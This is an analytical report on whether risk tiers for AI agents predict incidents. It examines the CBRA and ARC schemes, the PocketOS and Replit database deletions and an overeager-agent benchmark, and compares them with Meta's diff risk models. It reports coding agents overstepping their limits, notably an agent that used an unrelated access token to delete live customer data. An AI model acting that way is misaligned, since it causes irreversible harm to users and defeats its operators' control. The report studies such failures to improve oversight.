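# Can capability-based risk tiers predict which AI agent deployments cause incidents?

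## What a risk tier claims about an agent deployment

AI agents are computer systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and moving money, often over many steps. A person may check every step, some steps or none. Before deploying an agent, many organisations now assign it a risk tier, usually low, medium or high, based on what it can do, how independently it acts and what it can reach. The tier determines how much oversight the agent gets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), for example, requires documentation and a log of actions for low-tier agents, and controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring for high-tier ones.

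It is still unknown whether these tiers predict which agents will cause harm. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded the tiers of a known set of agents in advance and then compared how often each tier caused an incident. Lists of public failures can't answer the question because they leave out the agents that worked without trouble. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and warn, for this reason, that their catalogue does not support risk scores for deployments. Software engineers, by contrast, have checked change risk models, which estimate before release how likely a code or system change is to cause a failure, against records of what later failed.

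### The terms, in one case

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, a news report based on the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated part of the company's files. The volume held live customer data, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

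An agent deployment is one AI agent used in one setting, together with its model, tools, permissions, users and human supervision. The PocketOS deployment included the token and Railway's deletion rules as well as Cursor and Claude. The same model at another company, with a token that grants fewer permissions, is a different deployment and could belong in a different tier.

Capability is what an agent is able to do, which differs from what it is permitted to do and how reliably it does it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability and permission on separate five-step scales. It describes an agent at ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. The agent can plan and finish the whole job from a single goal, which puts it on the fourth step for capability. The company runs it on the third step for permission, with a person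 approving consequential actions, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data downstream.

Permission was less clear at PocketOS. Crane says the company created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A reviewer filling in a tiering form that week might well have written "staging environment, domain settings" and, from that mistaken description, scored the agent's reach as small.

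The autonomy level is how far an agent acts without a person approving each step. Kumar and colleagues code it from the authority the agent exercised in the event, not from the product's marketing. In a similar case from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database. They label that agent semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, though within a task that a user had delegated. This is a sensible way to code a past event, but a reviewer who assigns a tier before deployment knows only the autonomy that the settings are supposed to allow.

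An incident is an event in which a deployment actually harmed a real party. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, describes one such event. It classes the deletion as an incident because the harm was real rather than potential, and it cites a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, which reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. A weakness that has only been demonstrated is not an incident. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and Kumar and colleagues treat that case separately because nobody documented harm to a customer.

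A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through intervention or luck. Railway's dashboard held every volume deletion for 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The same bad decision could have ended as a near miss if the agent had used the dashboard. Whether an agent's error becomes an incident therefore depends partly on things that have little to do with the agent, which limits how well any rating of the agent could predict incidents.

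### How bad a failure would be, and how likely one is

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Someone who calls a deployment high-risk may mean either one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases its four tiers on the likely consequences of failure alone, and puts agents that deploy code in the second-highest. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, that tier is a fair warning about severity, but not an estimate of how often such agents fail. Other approaches mix probability and severity. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, and the agent's autonomy, as factors in risk.

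A deployment that could cause severe harm can be much less likely to cause an incident than one that could cause only minor harm. In one hypothetical deployment, a coding agent can delete a production database, but only after an engineer approves the command. The chance of a wrongful deletion is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the deletion would cost $5 million. In another, a customer service agent issues refunds without approval and wrongly pays out about 50 times a year, at $100 each. The expected loss is $5,000 a year in both cases. A reviewer thinking about the worst case would put the first agent in the high tier and the second in the low one, even though the second causes an incident nearly every week and the first will probably never cause any.

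A risk tier based only on consequences can be accurate even if high-tier deployments don't cause more incidents than others. The fair test is whether their failures do more damage. Asking which deployments cause incidents tests for likelihood, which such a tier doesn't measure.

Capability is an unreliable guide to how likely an agent is to take unauthorised actions, at least in the laboratory. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials over 500 scenarios in which coding agents were given harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder. It counts how often the agents did something nobody had authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a set of production credentials. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in anywhere from 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the software framework around it. The framework that stops to ask before continuing had much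 lower rates than the more permissive ones. In a set of paired scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate from zero to 17.1%. These are benchmark trials, so they don't measure the rate of harm in real use, but they show that the likelihood of an unauthorised action can vary a great deal while the underlying model stays the same.

AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, makes much the same distinction in its work on risk tiers. It wants modelling that shows what risks a system poses, not just whether a harmful capability exists.

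### Scoring a tier against what happened

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 deployments for a year and places 200 of them in the high tier at the start. During the year, 20 of the 1,000 cause an incident, including 8 of the 200 in the high tier.

| | Deployments | Caused an incident | Caused none | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 200 | 8 | 192 | 4.0% |
| All other tiers | 800 | 12 | 788 | 1.5% |
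| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

The base rate is the share of all deployments that end in an incident, here 2%. Precision is the share of high-tier deployments that caused one, here 8 out of 200, or 4%. Recall is the share of all incident-causing deployments that the organisation had placed in the high tier, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. High-tier agents were more than two and a half times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, but 12 of the 20 incidents came from agents that nobody had marked as high risk.

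Low precision is partly unavoidable when incidents are rare. Even a perfect reviewer who had to select 200 deployments would catch all 20 that cause incidents but also flag 180 that don't, for a precision of 10%. Accuracy, the share of deployments that the organisation classified correctly, is misleading here because calling every deployment safe scores 98% and catches no incidents, while the tiers in the table score only 79.6%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly warns that systems that predict risky agent behaviour can have high accuracy despite missing many risks when most cases are harmless.

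Discrimination is how well a rating ranks incident-causing deployments above the others. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen incident-causing deployment has a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table, the incident-causing deployment is in the high tier and the harmless one is outside it in 40% × 80.4% of such pairs, or about 32%. Another 56% of pairs are ties, because both deployments are in the high tier or both are outside it, and half of that is 28%. The AUC is therefore about 0.60, closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

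Calibration is the agreement between the incident rate a rating implies and the observed rate. Suppose the organisation's policy had defined a high tier as a 10% chance of an incident within the year and any other tier as a 1% chance. Given the observed rates of 4% and 1.5%, the policy's percentage would have been too high for the high tier and too low for the others. Correcting the percentages would fix the calibration but leave the AUC the same, since the deployments' ranking would not change. Most tiers have no percentage attached, so their calibration cannot be measured.

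### What "predicts" means

"Predicts" is used loosely in this field. In this report, a tier predicts incidents if, on later cases, it does better than both the base rate and simple alternatives, by enough to change which deployments get reviewed.

If the organisation in the table had filled its high tier at random, it would have matched the base rate on average, catching 4 of the 20, and would have caught 8 or more about 3% of the time. Catching 8 is therefore decent evidence that the tiers have some predictive value, though it rests on a small number of events. Checking a claim like this requires the counts. 15 Research Lab (2026) reports, from 150 deployments, that largely autonomous agents have 23 times the incident rate of agents that only make suggestions. This would be very useful if it could be checked, but the post does not count as a study because it names no author, gives no incident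 counts, does not define an incident, and recommends a product for the problem it describes.

Comparing the tiers with simpler predictors is a harder test. One such predictor is exposure, the amount of use over which incidents are counted. If the high-tier agents in the table ran three times as many tasks as the rest, they would have slightly fewer incidents per task, and a list of the busiest agents might predict incidents as well as the tiers do. Another predictor is whether the AI has more access than it needs. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, surveyed 205 security and platform leaders. Organisations whose AI had more access than it needed had an incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those that kept access to a minimum (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*). Teleport calls this the "single most predictive factor" it found. If the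 same held for individual deployments, this one question might predict incidents as well as an elaborate scoring form.

Teleport's survey can't establish that a risk tier predicts incidents, because it doesn't test ratings on later cases. Respondents described their access controls and their incidents at the same time, and companies often discover through an incident that an agent had too much access. PocketOS, for example, learned what its token could do from the deletion.

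*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) comes closest to testing tiers on recorded events, but it assigned tiers to 177 past incidents based on autonomy and the harm that had occurred, so all 41 events with tangible harm landed in the top tier by construction. The study also had no harmless deployments for comparison. Bahidika describes the result as an anchor, not as conclusive validation.

Two other works compare earlier assessments with later outcomes, but neither tests risk tiers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares companies' risk disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. In about half the cases it could match, the company involved had not previously disclosed that type of risk. This is roughly a measure of recall, but for whole companies. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of a change to one agent before the change goes live. The researchers tested two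 safety checks that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. The agent's existing logs were not enough to determine whether either check was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states predicted the rate of harm to within a preset margin of 1.5 percentage points and led to the same decisions as live runs. This is the right kind of test, but it took place in a sandbox.

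The last condition is practical. Suppose the organisation in the table can do 200 thorough reviews a year. Choosing by tier would select 8 of the 20 incident-causing deployments, while choosing at random would select 4 on average. Whether the extra 4 justify the tiering effort depends on what an incident costs and how often a review would prevent one. If a one-line rule, such as "review every agent that can write to a production database", selects nearly the same 200, then even tiers with a high AUC have hardly changed which deployments get reviewed.

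## How current schemes assign agents to tiers

In most tiering schemes, a reviewer scores the agent on several dimensions before deployment and then applies a rule that turns the scores into a tier. The rules differ a great deal. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, multiplies the scores, so low scores can offset a high one. The TrustX framework (ARC) puts an agent in the high tier if any of its scores is high.

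### Multiplying four scores

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), the reviewer first asks what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. The reviewer then scores four factors:

- Criticality: how much the organisation depends on the system, and what breaks if it is unavailable, wrong or hostile.
- Autonomy: how far the system can decide and act without human approval.
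- Permission: what the system can read, write, execute or delegate.
- Impact: the most harm it could plausibly do in one adverse event.

The risk score is the product of four scores, for criticality, autonomy, permission and impact. Safeguards reduce it; for example, enforced approvals lower the autonomy score, and short-lived credentials lower the permission score. A low-tier system needs only a core subset of the Alliance's more than 240 controls, and organisations may fast-track its approval. A high-tier system needs nearly all the controls.

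The white paper gives two worked examples. A tool that suggests content to marketers scores 1 on every factor, for a total of 1. An agent that can change access policies in a company's live systems scores a total of 48.

The second total, 48, doesn't match that agent's scores, which the paper lists as 3, 2, 3 and 3 and which multiply to 54. The paper also describes the scale as having five points, but its scoring table runs from 1 to 3. No four scores in that range can multiply to 48, because 48 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, which would take five scores. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview from two weeks earlier, has the same 48, so the example may come from a draft with a longer scale.

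The white paper has no numerical cut-offs either and describes the tiers in words, from minimal consequences to severe or catastrophic ones. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a web guide to measuring AI risk, reports a scale of 1 to 4 for CBRA, with medium starting at 7 and high at 25. That scale allows a score of 48, but it conflicts with the Alliance's own table. Gamut's *ACRS*, a vendor's scheme that also multiplies four scores from 1 to 3, starts medium at 9 and high at 37. An agent with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2 gets 36, which is medium under ACRS but would be high with a cut-off of 25. Neither source cites incident data for its cut-offs.

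Multiplying the scores also assumes more than the scale supports. The scores are ordinal, so they show only which of two levels is higher, but multiplication treats a medium as exactly twice a low and a high as exactly one and a half times a medium on every factor. Suppose one agent scores 3, 3, 1 and 1, for a product of 9, and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a product of 8. The first agent ranks higher. Renumbering the three levels as 1, 3 and 4 keeps their order but changes the products to 16 and 27, so the second agent then ranks higher.

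*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* adds that multiplication assumes the factors are independent. In CBRA the factors overlap by definition. The reviewer considers the autonomy and permissions the organisation has granted when judging impact, so broad permissions can raise the total twice.

The product can also hide a serious problem. An agent with the highest possible impact and the lowest score on everything else gets 3 out of a possible 81, less than an agent that is medium on two factors and low on the others. The Cloud Security Alliance partly addresses this by telling reviewers to keep all four scores along with the product. It also presents the multiplication as an advantage, because a small improvement in permissions can cut the score sharply. Going from medium to low permission halves the score, but nobody has shown that it halves the harm or the number of incidents. The white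 paper supports its method with examples and analogies to other fields, but doesn't compare scores with outcomes.

### One high score is enough

ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its reach across systems, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and how long it keeps memories. Liu and colleagues put an agent in the high tier if any dimension scores 3, or if the agent is fully autonomous, meaning its user can only watch. A group of agents working together gets the tier of its highest-tier member.

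An agent with no 3s is medium if it has at least one 2, and low only if all twelve scores are 1. The framework also computes an average score, which is meant to help separate medium from low. Under the published rules, the average has no effect on that distinction, because any agent that averages above 1 already has a 2 or a 3.

The framework lets one score decide the tier because averages can hide concentrated risks. In one of its illustrations, a system that advises people on decisions averages only 1.42 but scores 3 for data sensitivity because it handles regulated data, such as clinical or financial records. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, as they can when CBRA multiplies its scores.

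This rule can make the high tier very large. Suppose each of the twelve dimensions independently has a 10% chance of scoring 3. The chance that an agent has no 3s is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so about 72% of agents would have at least one 3 and be high risk. With a 5% chance per dimension, 46% of agents would still be high risk.

Real scores aren't independent. An agent that reaches many systems can usually affect many people too, so the same agents will tend to get several 3s, and the high tier will be smaller than calculated here. If the same 10% of agents got all the 3s, only 10% would be high risk. Still, of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are high, three are medium and none is low. Even an autocomplete tool that only suggests code is medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. The framework's table of coding assistants gives low as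 the expected tier for such a tool.

A tier that holds 72% of deployments would include about 72% of those that cause incidents even if reviewers filled it at random, so high recall would be weak evidence that the scoring is good.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and reply that flagging a high-risk property early lets developers build safeguards around it, which helps the product last. Oversight may have this benefit, but it would have it even if high-tier agents had no more incidents than others. The seven sets of scores are illustrations rather than assessments of real systems. They acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and they do not test the tiers against outcomes.

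### What an agent may do, and what its reviewers really do

CBRA and ARC each produce a single tier, so a stronger agent in a safer setup can get the same tier as a weaker agent. The ExxonMobil framework treats capability and permission separately. Zheng and colleagues use capability to set an upper limit on how much autonomy an agent could have, then ask whether the risk at a given level of permission is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even with full human control, the developers must redesign the application.

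One of the company's agents helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan an analysis, query databases and run calculations, which puts it at the third of five capability levels. The company only lets it give advice, which puts it at the second permission level. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

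This matters for prediction because a company can change an agent's permissions overnight without changing its capability, so a tier based on capability alone would stay the same. The framework still leaves companies the hard judgement of whether a risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaire for this, and other companies must supply their own. Zheng and colleagues present two deployed agents to demonstrate that the approach works, but they report no incident rates. They leave the question of how much level assignments vary to future work.

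*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a profile for each deployment that states its autonomy level, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and its controls. At the third of five autonomy levels, a person approves every material action, and the approval log has to show that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the deployment moves up to the fourth level, even if its settings still require approval.

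The draft also suggests testing the reviewers. The institution would occasionally insert a harmless but clearly wrong proposal, block it before it takes effect, and count how often the reviewers notice. This could reveal whether reviewers read the requests they approve, which neither CBRA nor ARC measures directly. An approval step lowers the autonomy score in both, and whoever scores the agent before launch has no log of how reviewers handle requests.

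The main practical difficulty is that approval logs exist only after people have used the agent, so an institution would need to run a pilot or assign a provisional level and revise it. Hsu and colleagues have not yet validated the profiles against outcomes. Their open research questions include how consistently reviewers classify an agent's autonomy and which parts of a profile best predict real incidents.

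### The PocketOS agent under two schemes

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database is a useful test case, though it is easier to score in hindsight. The table shows one plausible set of scores from a reviewer who believed that the agent worked only in a staging environment and that its token could only manage web domains. The scores beside them are based on what the token actually allowed.

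| | Reviewer's mistaken description | Actual access |
|---|---|---|
| CBRA: criticality | 2 | 3 |
| CBRA: autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| CBRA: permission | 2 | 3 |
| CBRA: impact | 1 | 3 |
| CBRA: total | 12 | 81 |
| ARC: highest score on any dimension | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| ARC: tier | Medium or high | High |

Under the mistaken description, the agent helps employees work faster, runs a series of commands without approval for each one, and can make limited changes where mistakes do little harm. Its CBRA score of 12 would be medium with either set of cut-offs above. A reviewer who used the white paper's descriptions could even have rated it low, because the Cloud Security Alliance lists a code-generation assistant for ordinary software among its low-risk examples, though that example assumes that developers check the code before using it.

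Under ARC, the agent's tier depends on whether the reviewer notices that it could reach Railway's systems. Access to third-party systems scores 3, which puts the agent in the high tier even if the reviewer knows nothing about the token. A reviewer who considered only the staging copy might give it no score above 2, which would put it in the medium tier.

Both schemes put the agent in the high tier once the reviewer knows what the token can do, so in this case the error in the description matters more than the choice of scheme. Hsu and colleagues try to catch such errors by comparing an institution's written policy with the permissions its credentials actually have. They also say that if an institution can't list every tool an agent can use, the deployment deserves close scrutiny whatever its claimed tier. Such a check might have exposed the problem at PocketOS if it had included the token,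 which was in an unrelated file.

The two schemes differ more clearly on a hospital tool that flags possible tumours for doctors. The Cloud Security Alliance says the tool would probably be medium risk, since doctors still make the final diagnosis. Under ARC, access to regulated patient data is enough to make it high risk. Incident data could help show which tier fits better, but only if hospitals recorded the tiers before deployment.

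### From possible harm to frequent harm

Using these tiers to predict incidents relies on an argument that the schemes rarely spell out. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with more capability, autonomy and access can do more damage.
2. An agent that can do more damage will do damage more often.
3. The extra oversight that high-tier agents get doesn't cancel out the difference.
4. So high-tier deployments cause more incidents.

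The first premise is true almost by definition, since an agent without access to a database can't delete it. Whether oversight cancels out the difference is hard to measure and needs its own treatment. The argument is weakest when it moves from possible damage to frequent damage, though some designers accept that step. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier work on harms from algorithmic systems as showing that the likelihood and severity of harm increase with an agent's freedom to act.

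It is reasonable to expect that high-tier agents would cause more incidents if everything else were equal. The number of incidents a deployment causes is roughly the number of actions it takes, multiplied by the share of actions that are errors, the share of errors that could do harm, and the share of those that nobody stops. Broad permissions make more errors harmful, and high autonomy means that people stop fewer of them.

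Agents in different tiers are also likely to differ in how much people use them and how often they make mistakes, and none of CBRA's four factors or ARC's twelve dimensions measures either. Suppose a high-tier agent takes 1,000 actions a month and 0.5% of them are errors. If half of those errors could do harm and people stop 80% of the harmful ones, the agent causes an incident every two months on average. A low-tier agent might take 50,000 actions a month with an error rate of 2%. Even if only 1% of its errors could do harm and people stop half of those, it causes five incidents a month, ten times as many as the high-tier agent, though they would probably be minor.

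Organisations may also give the most freedom to the agents that make the fewest mistakes, which would weaken the link between a high tier and frequent incidents.

Better capability doesn't automatically make an agent more reliable, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), so capability may be a poor stand-in for the error rate. The paper treats reliability as a separate property with four parts: how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. CBRA and ARC deal mostly with severity.

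*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

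We would expect much of that drop from small error rates adding up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The same calculation applies to agents, but the effect is larger because they take so many steps. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 actions.

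The comparison between models is stronger evidence against the idea that capability can predict errors. Kelly and colleagues report results for 12 representative models. All 12 scored between 98.5% and 100% when they needed to succeed only once per family, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. A reviewer who asked only whether each model could do these tasks would have rated all 12 about the same.

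Models may also rank differently on capability than on consistency. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents that analyse satellite images for changes in land, includes 226 questions that each model tried three times. DeepSeek Flash was more capable in the sense that it answered 203 of them correctly at least once, compared with 186 for GPT-6.1 Terra. But it was less reliable, answering only 154 correctly all three times, compared with 166 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

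The two benchmarks show that models with similar capability can have very different error rates, so a reviewer can't infer one from the other. The framework around the model matters too, as the coding trials by Qu and colleagues showed. These results don't show that more capable models are generally less reliable. In *EarthRecord*, the models that most often answered correctly all three times also did well on the looser measure. A wrong answer about a satellite image also isn't an incident.

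In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, Zheng and colleagues limit each component to a chain of about three or four reasoning steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. Their capability scale does not account for chain length, so a company that let the same components run for fifty steps might give its system the same rating and see many more errors.

### The case for ranking consequences only

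The designers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that their tiers were never meant to forecast how often agents fail. The Cloud Security Alliance says it sorts systems by how much harm they could cause, rather than solely by technical factors or the likelihood of failure. It compares this to security standards for industrial control systems, where threats change but the potential impact of a failure stays the same. Its press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2025), calls the method "consequence-driven" and says the score measures potential consequences.

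Assigning tiers by potential harm is a sensible way to handle new technology. A new agent has no failure record, and its error rate may change with the next model update. The damage from losing a production database is much easier to estimate. Waiting for incident data also works badly for rare disasters. If one deployment in 10,000 causes a catastrophe each year, an organisation with 1,000 deployments would wait ten years on average to see its first.

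The defence fits *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, whose tiers rest on consequences alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* also describes its severity ratings for particular failures as illustrative and its wider framework as not yet validated. The defence fits CBRA less clearly, because CBRA's impact factor already covers the most harm an agent could plausibly do given its autonomy and permissions. Multiplying by autonomy again either counts autonomy twice or brings in likelihood, since human approval mainly stops some errors before they do harm.

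Frequency also matters again once organisations use the tiers. In the press release, Pete Chronis, who co-chairs the group behind CBRA, says that it lets companies match governance spending to "actual risk exposure", which depends on how often agents fail as well as how badly. An organisation that fast-tracks a low-tier agent is assuming that its failures will do little harm in total, even if there are many of them. For a customer service agent that handles 50,000 requests a month, that assumption could easily be wrong.

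Even a tier that ranks only consequences can be checked against incidents. A low tier implies a limit on how much harm a deployment can do, so one severe incident from a low-tier agent is strong evidence that the reviewer scored it wrongly or that the scheme left something out. A severe incident from a high-tier agent is merely consistent with its tier. To check this, an organisation would only need to record the loss from each incident alongside the deployment's original tier. Near misses would also help if investigators could estimate the damage they would have caused.

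Two easier checks don't require incident data. An organisation could have several reviewers score the same agents separately and see how often they choose the same tier. It could also compare the access the reviewers recorded for each agent with what the agent's credentials permit. If the reviewers disagree often or record access incorrectly, the tiers won't rank consequences reliably, whichever formula the organisation uses.

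## How well change risk models predict software failures

Software companies have a problem much like the one risk tiers are supposed to solve. They make too many code changes to examine each one closely, and only a few will cause a failure. Their change risk models usually rate diffs, which are proposed sets of edits to a codebase that engineers review and release as a unit.

The best change risk models predict failures clearly better than guessing. In a test at Meta, the 10% of diffs with the highest predicted risk accounted for 42% of later serious failures, but only about 1 in 140 of those diffs caused one. There is much less evidence about how well these models work in live use.

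### How engineers build a model

The first step is to link past failures to the changes that caused them. Meta calls a serious failure a SEV, short for site event. A SEV might be an outage in a core product or a serious privacy, security or billing problem. Staff review every SEV and record its trigger, which is often a diff but sometimes a hardware fault or a surge in traffic.

The engineers then compute features of each diff, using only what they could have known before its release. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the features behind Meta's Diff Risk Score:

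- Size: how many lines the diff adds and deletes, relative to the length of the file.
- Spread: how many files it changes, and how many people have edited them.
- History: whether the file or its folder has been involved in an earlier SEV.
- Criticality: whether the file belongs to a critical service.
- Complexity: how complicated the logic in the files is, and which programming languages they use.
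- Experience and ownership: how many diffs the author has landed (merged into the codebase), and whether the author created the file.

The next step is to fit a model to past diffs. Meta's original model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Fitting sets the weights so that diffs that caused SEVs get high probabilities and the rest get low ones. Only 0.23% of the training diffs had caused a SEV, so Abreu and colleagues resampled the data to include one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. This makes the raw probabilities far too high, but Meta can still use them to rank diffs and hold back the riskiest few.

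Finally, the engineers test the model on later changes. Abreu and colleagues trained on 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023. They didn't resample the test data, so it kept the true base rate of 0.17%.

### Wrong labels and late labels

Few companies trace failures as carefully as Meta does. Researchers usually rely on an algorithm called SZZ. As Kamei, Shihab and colleagues describe in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), SZZ searches the descriptions of changes for words such as "fixed" and for bug report IDs, then checks the bug tracker to confirm that each matching change fixed a bug. It then finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered, and labels that change as the cause.

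The SZZ algorithm looks for the change that introduced a bug by tracing the history of the lines its fix modified, but it can pick the wrong change. Suppose an engineer writes a faulty calculation in March and a colleague re-indents the line in May. When someone repairs the calculation in June, a basic version of SZZ attributes the bug to the May change. If the bug was a missing check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no earlier line to trace. If nobody ever reports a bug, the change that caused it stays labeled "clean".

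Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that this kind of tracing can be extremely inaccurate, and that this has large effects on the models that depend on it. Random errors in the labels tend to make a model look worse than it is, but systematic errors can make it look better. For instance, if SZZ tends to mislabel large changes as the cause of failures because they touch more lines, a model that simply flags large changes will score better than it should.

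Labels can also take months to arrive. Engineers may trace an outage to a diff within hours, but they can call a diff clean only after waiting long enough for problems to appear. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* that the causes of defects shift as a project changes, so a model needs recent examples, but the most recent ones don't have reliable labels yet. Shortening the wait gives the model newer examples, but more diffs get labeled clean before their bugs are found.

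Song and colleagues propose that developers inspect flagged changes immediately and feed their verdicts back to the model, though feedback on unflagged changes would still be delayed. In experiments on 14 GitHub projects, the method improved predictions as long as developers inspected enough changes and judged them accurately enough.

The delay also makes it easy to run a misleading test. If researchers shuffle the changes before splitting them into training and test sets, the model can learn from an outage in June and then be tested on a diff to the same file from March. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and others, who found that ignoring the order of changes can make models look better than they would be in practice.

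### Eleven projects, and one company's developers

Kamei and colleagues ran the best-known early test, on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. Their logistic regression used up to 14 features and averaged 68% accuracy, 64% recall and 34% precision.

Accuracy is misleading here too, since calling every change clean would have been about 80% accurate in the open-source projects. An average open-source project had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would have flagged 3.4 changes a day, including 1.3 of the 1.9 that introduced a defect. That is a useful reduction in review work for a team that can't review everything, but the test used random splits, and most of the labels came from SZZ or a rougher version of it.

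Kamei and colleagues also considered reviewers with limited time. They assumed that the effort of reviewing a change is proportional to the number of lines it modifies, and that reviewers have time for only 20% of all modified lines. Reviewing changes at random would find about 20% of the harmful ones. Reviewing the changes the model rated riskiest first found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones.

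The model did worse than chance because it favoured large changes, which used up the reviewers' time. Kamei and colleagues then built a model that predicted defects per modified line, and it found 35% of the harmful changes with the same effort. So a model that ranks changes correctly by risk can still put them in a bad order for review.

In *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (2012), Shihab, Hassan and colleagues asked more than 450 developers in over 60 teams at one large company to mark their changes as risky or not when submitting them. The developers rated more than 7,000 changes over a year. A change was supposed to count as risky if it needed extra review or testing, whether or not it later caused a bug.

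Criteria varied across developers and teams. Models fitted to individual developers had 87% better precision than random guessing, compared with 37% for models fitted to whole teams. Recall was about 67%. These figures measure how well the models predicted developers' opinions, not failures. The study is still relevant to risk tiers because a tier also records someone's opinion, and these developers applied the same instruction differently.

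### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's test is stronger than either of these because it covered serious failures, relied on experts to identify their causes, and tested the models on later diffs. Abreu and colleagues compared the logistic regression with several language models. The best was a 13-billion-parameter model based on Code Llama. They trained it on Meta's past diffs, then fine-tuned it to predict whether a diff had caused a SEV.

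Meta "gates" a diff by holding it back from release until someone deals with the risk or approves an exception. The table shows how many SEVs each model would have caught if Meta had gated the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs. The last column is calculated from the 305 SEVs in the test data, assuming one diff per SEV.

| Diffs gated | SEVs caught by logistic regression | SEVs caught by best language model | Gated diffs that caused a SEV (best model) |
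|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | about 0.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | about 0.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | about 0.3% |

The language model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many SEVs as the regression at the three levels. The advantage at 50% is only about 12 SEVs, so it could be partly luck. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a rough AUC of 0.70 for the regression and 0.76 for the language model, and the true values are probably a little higher.

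At every gating level, at least 99% of the gated diffs would have been harmless, mostly because SEVs are rare. Diffs in the riskiest 5% were still about five times as likely to cause a SEV as the average diff, which is useful to know if the extra check takes little effort.

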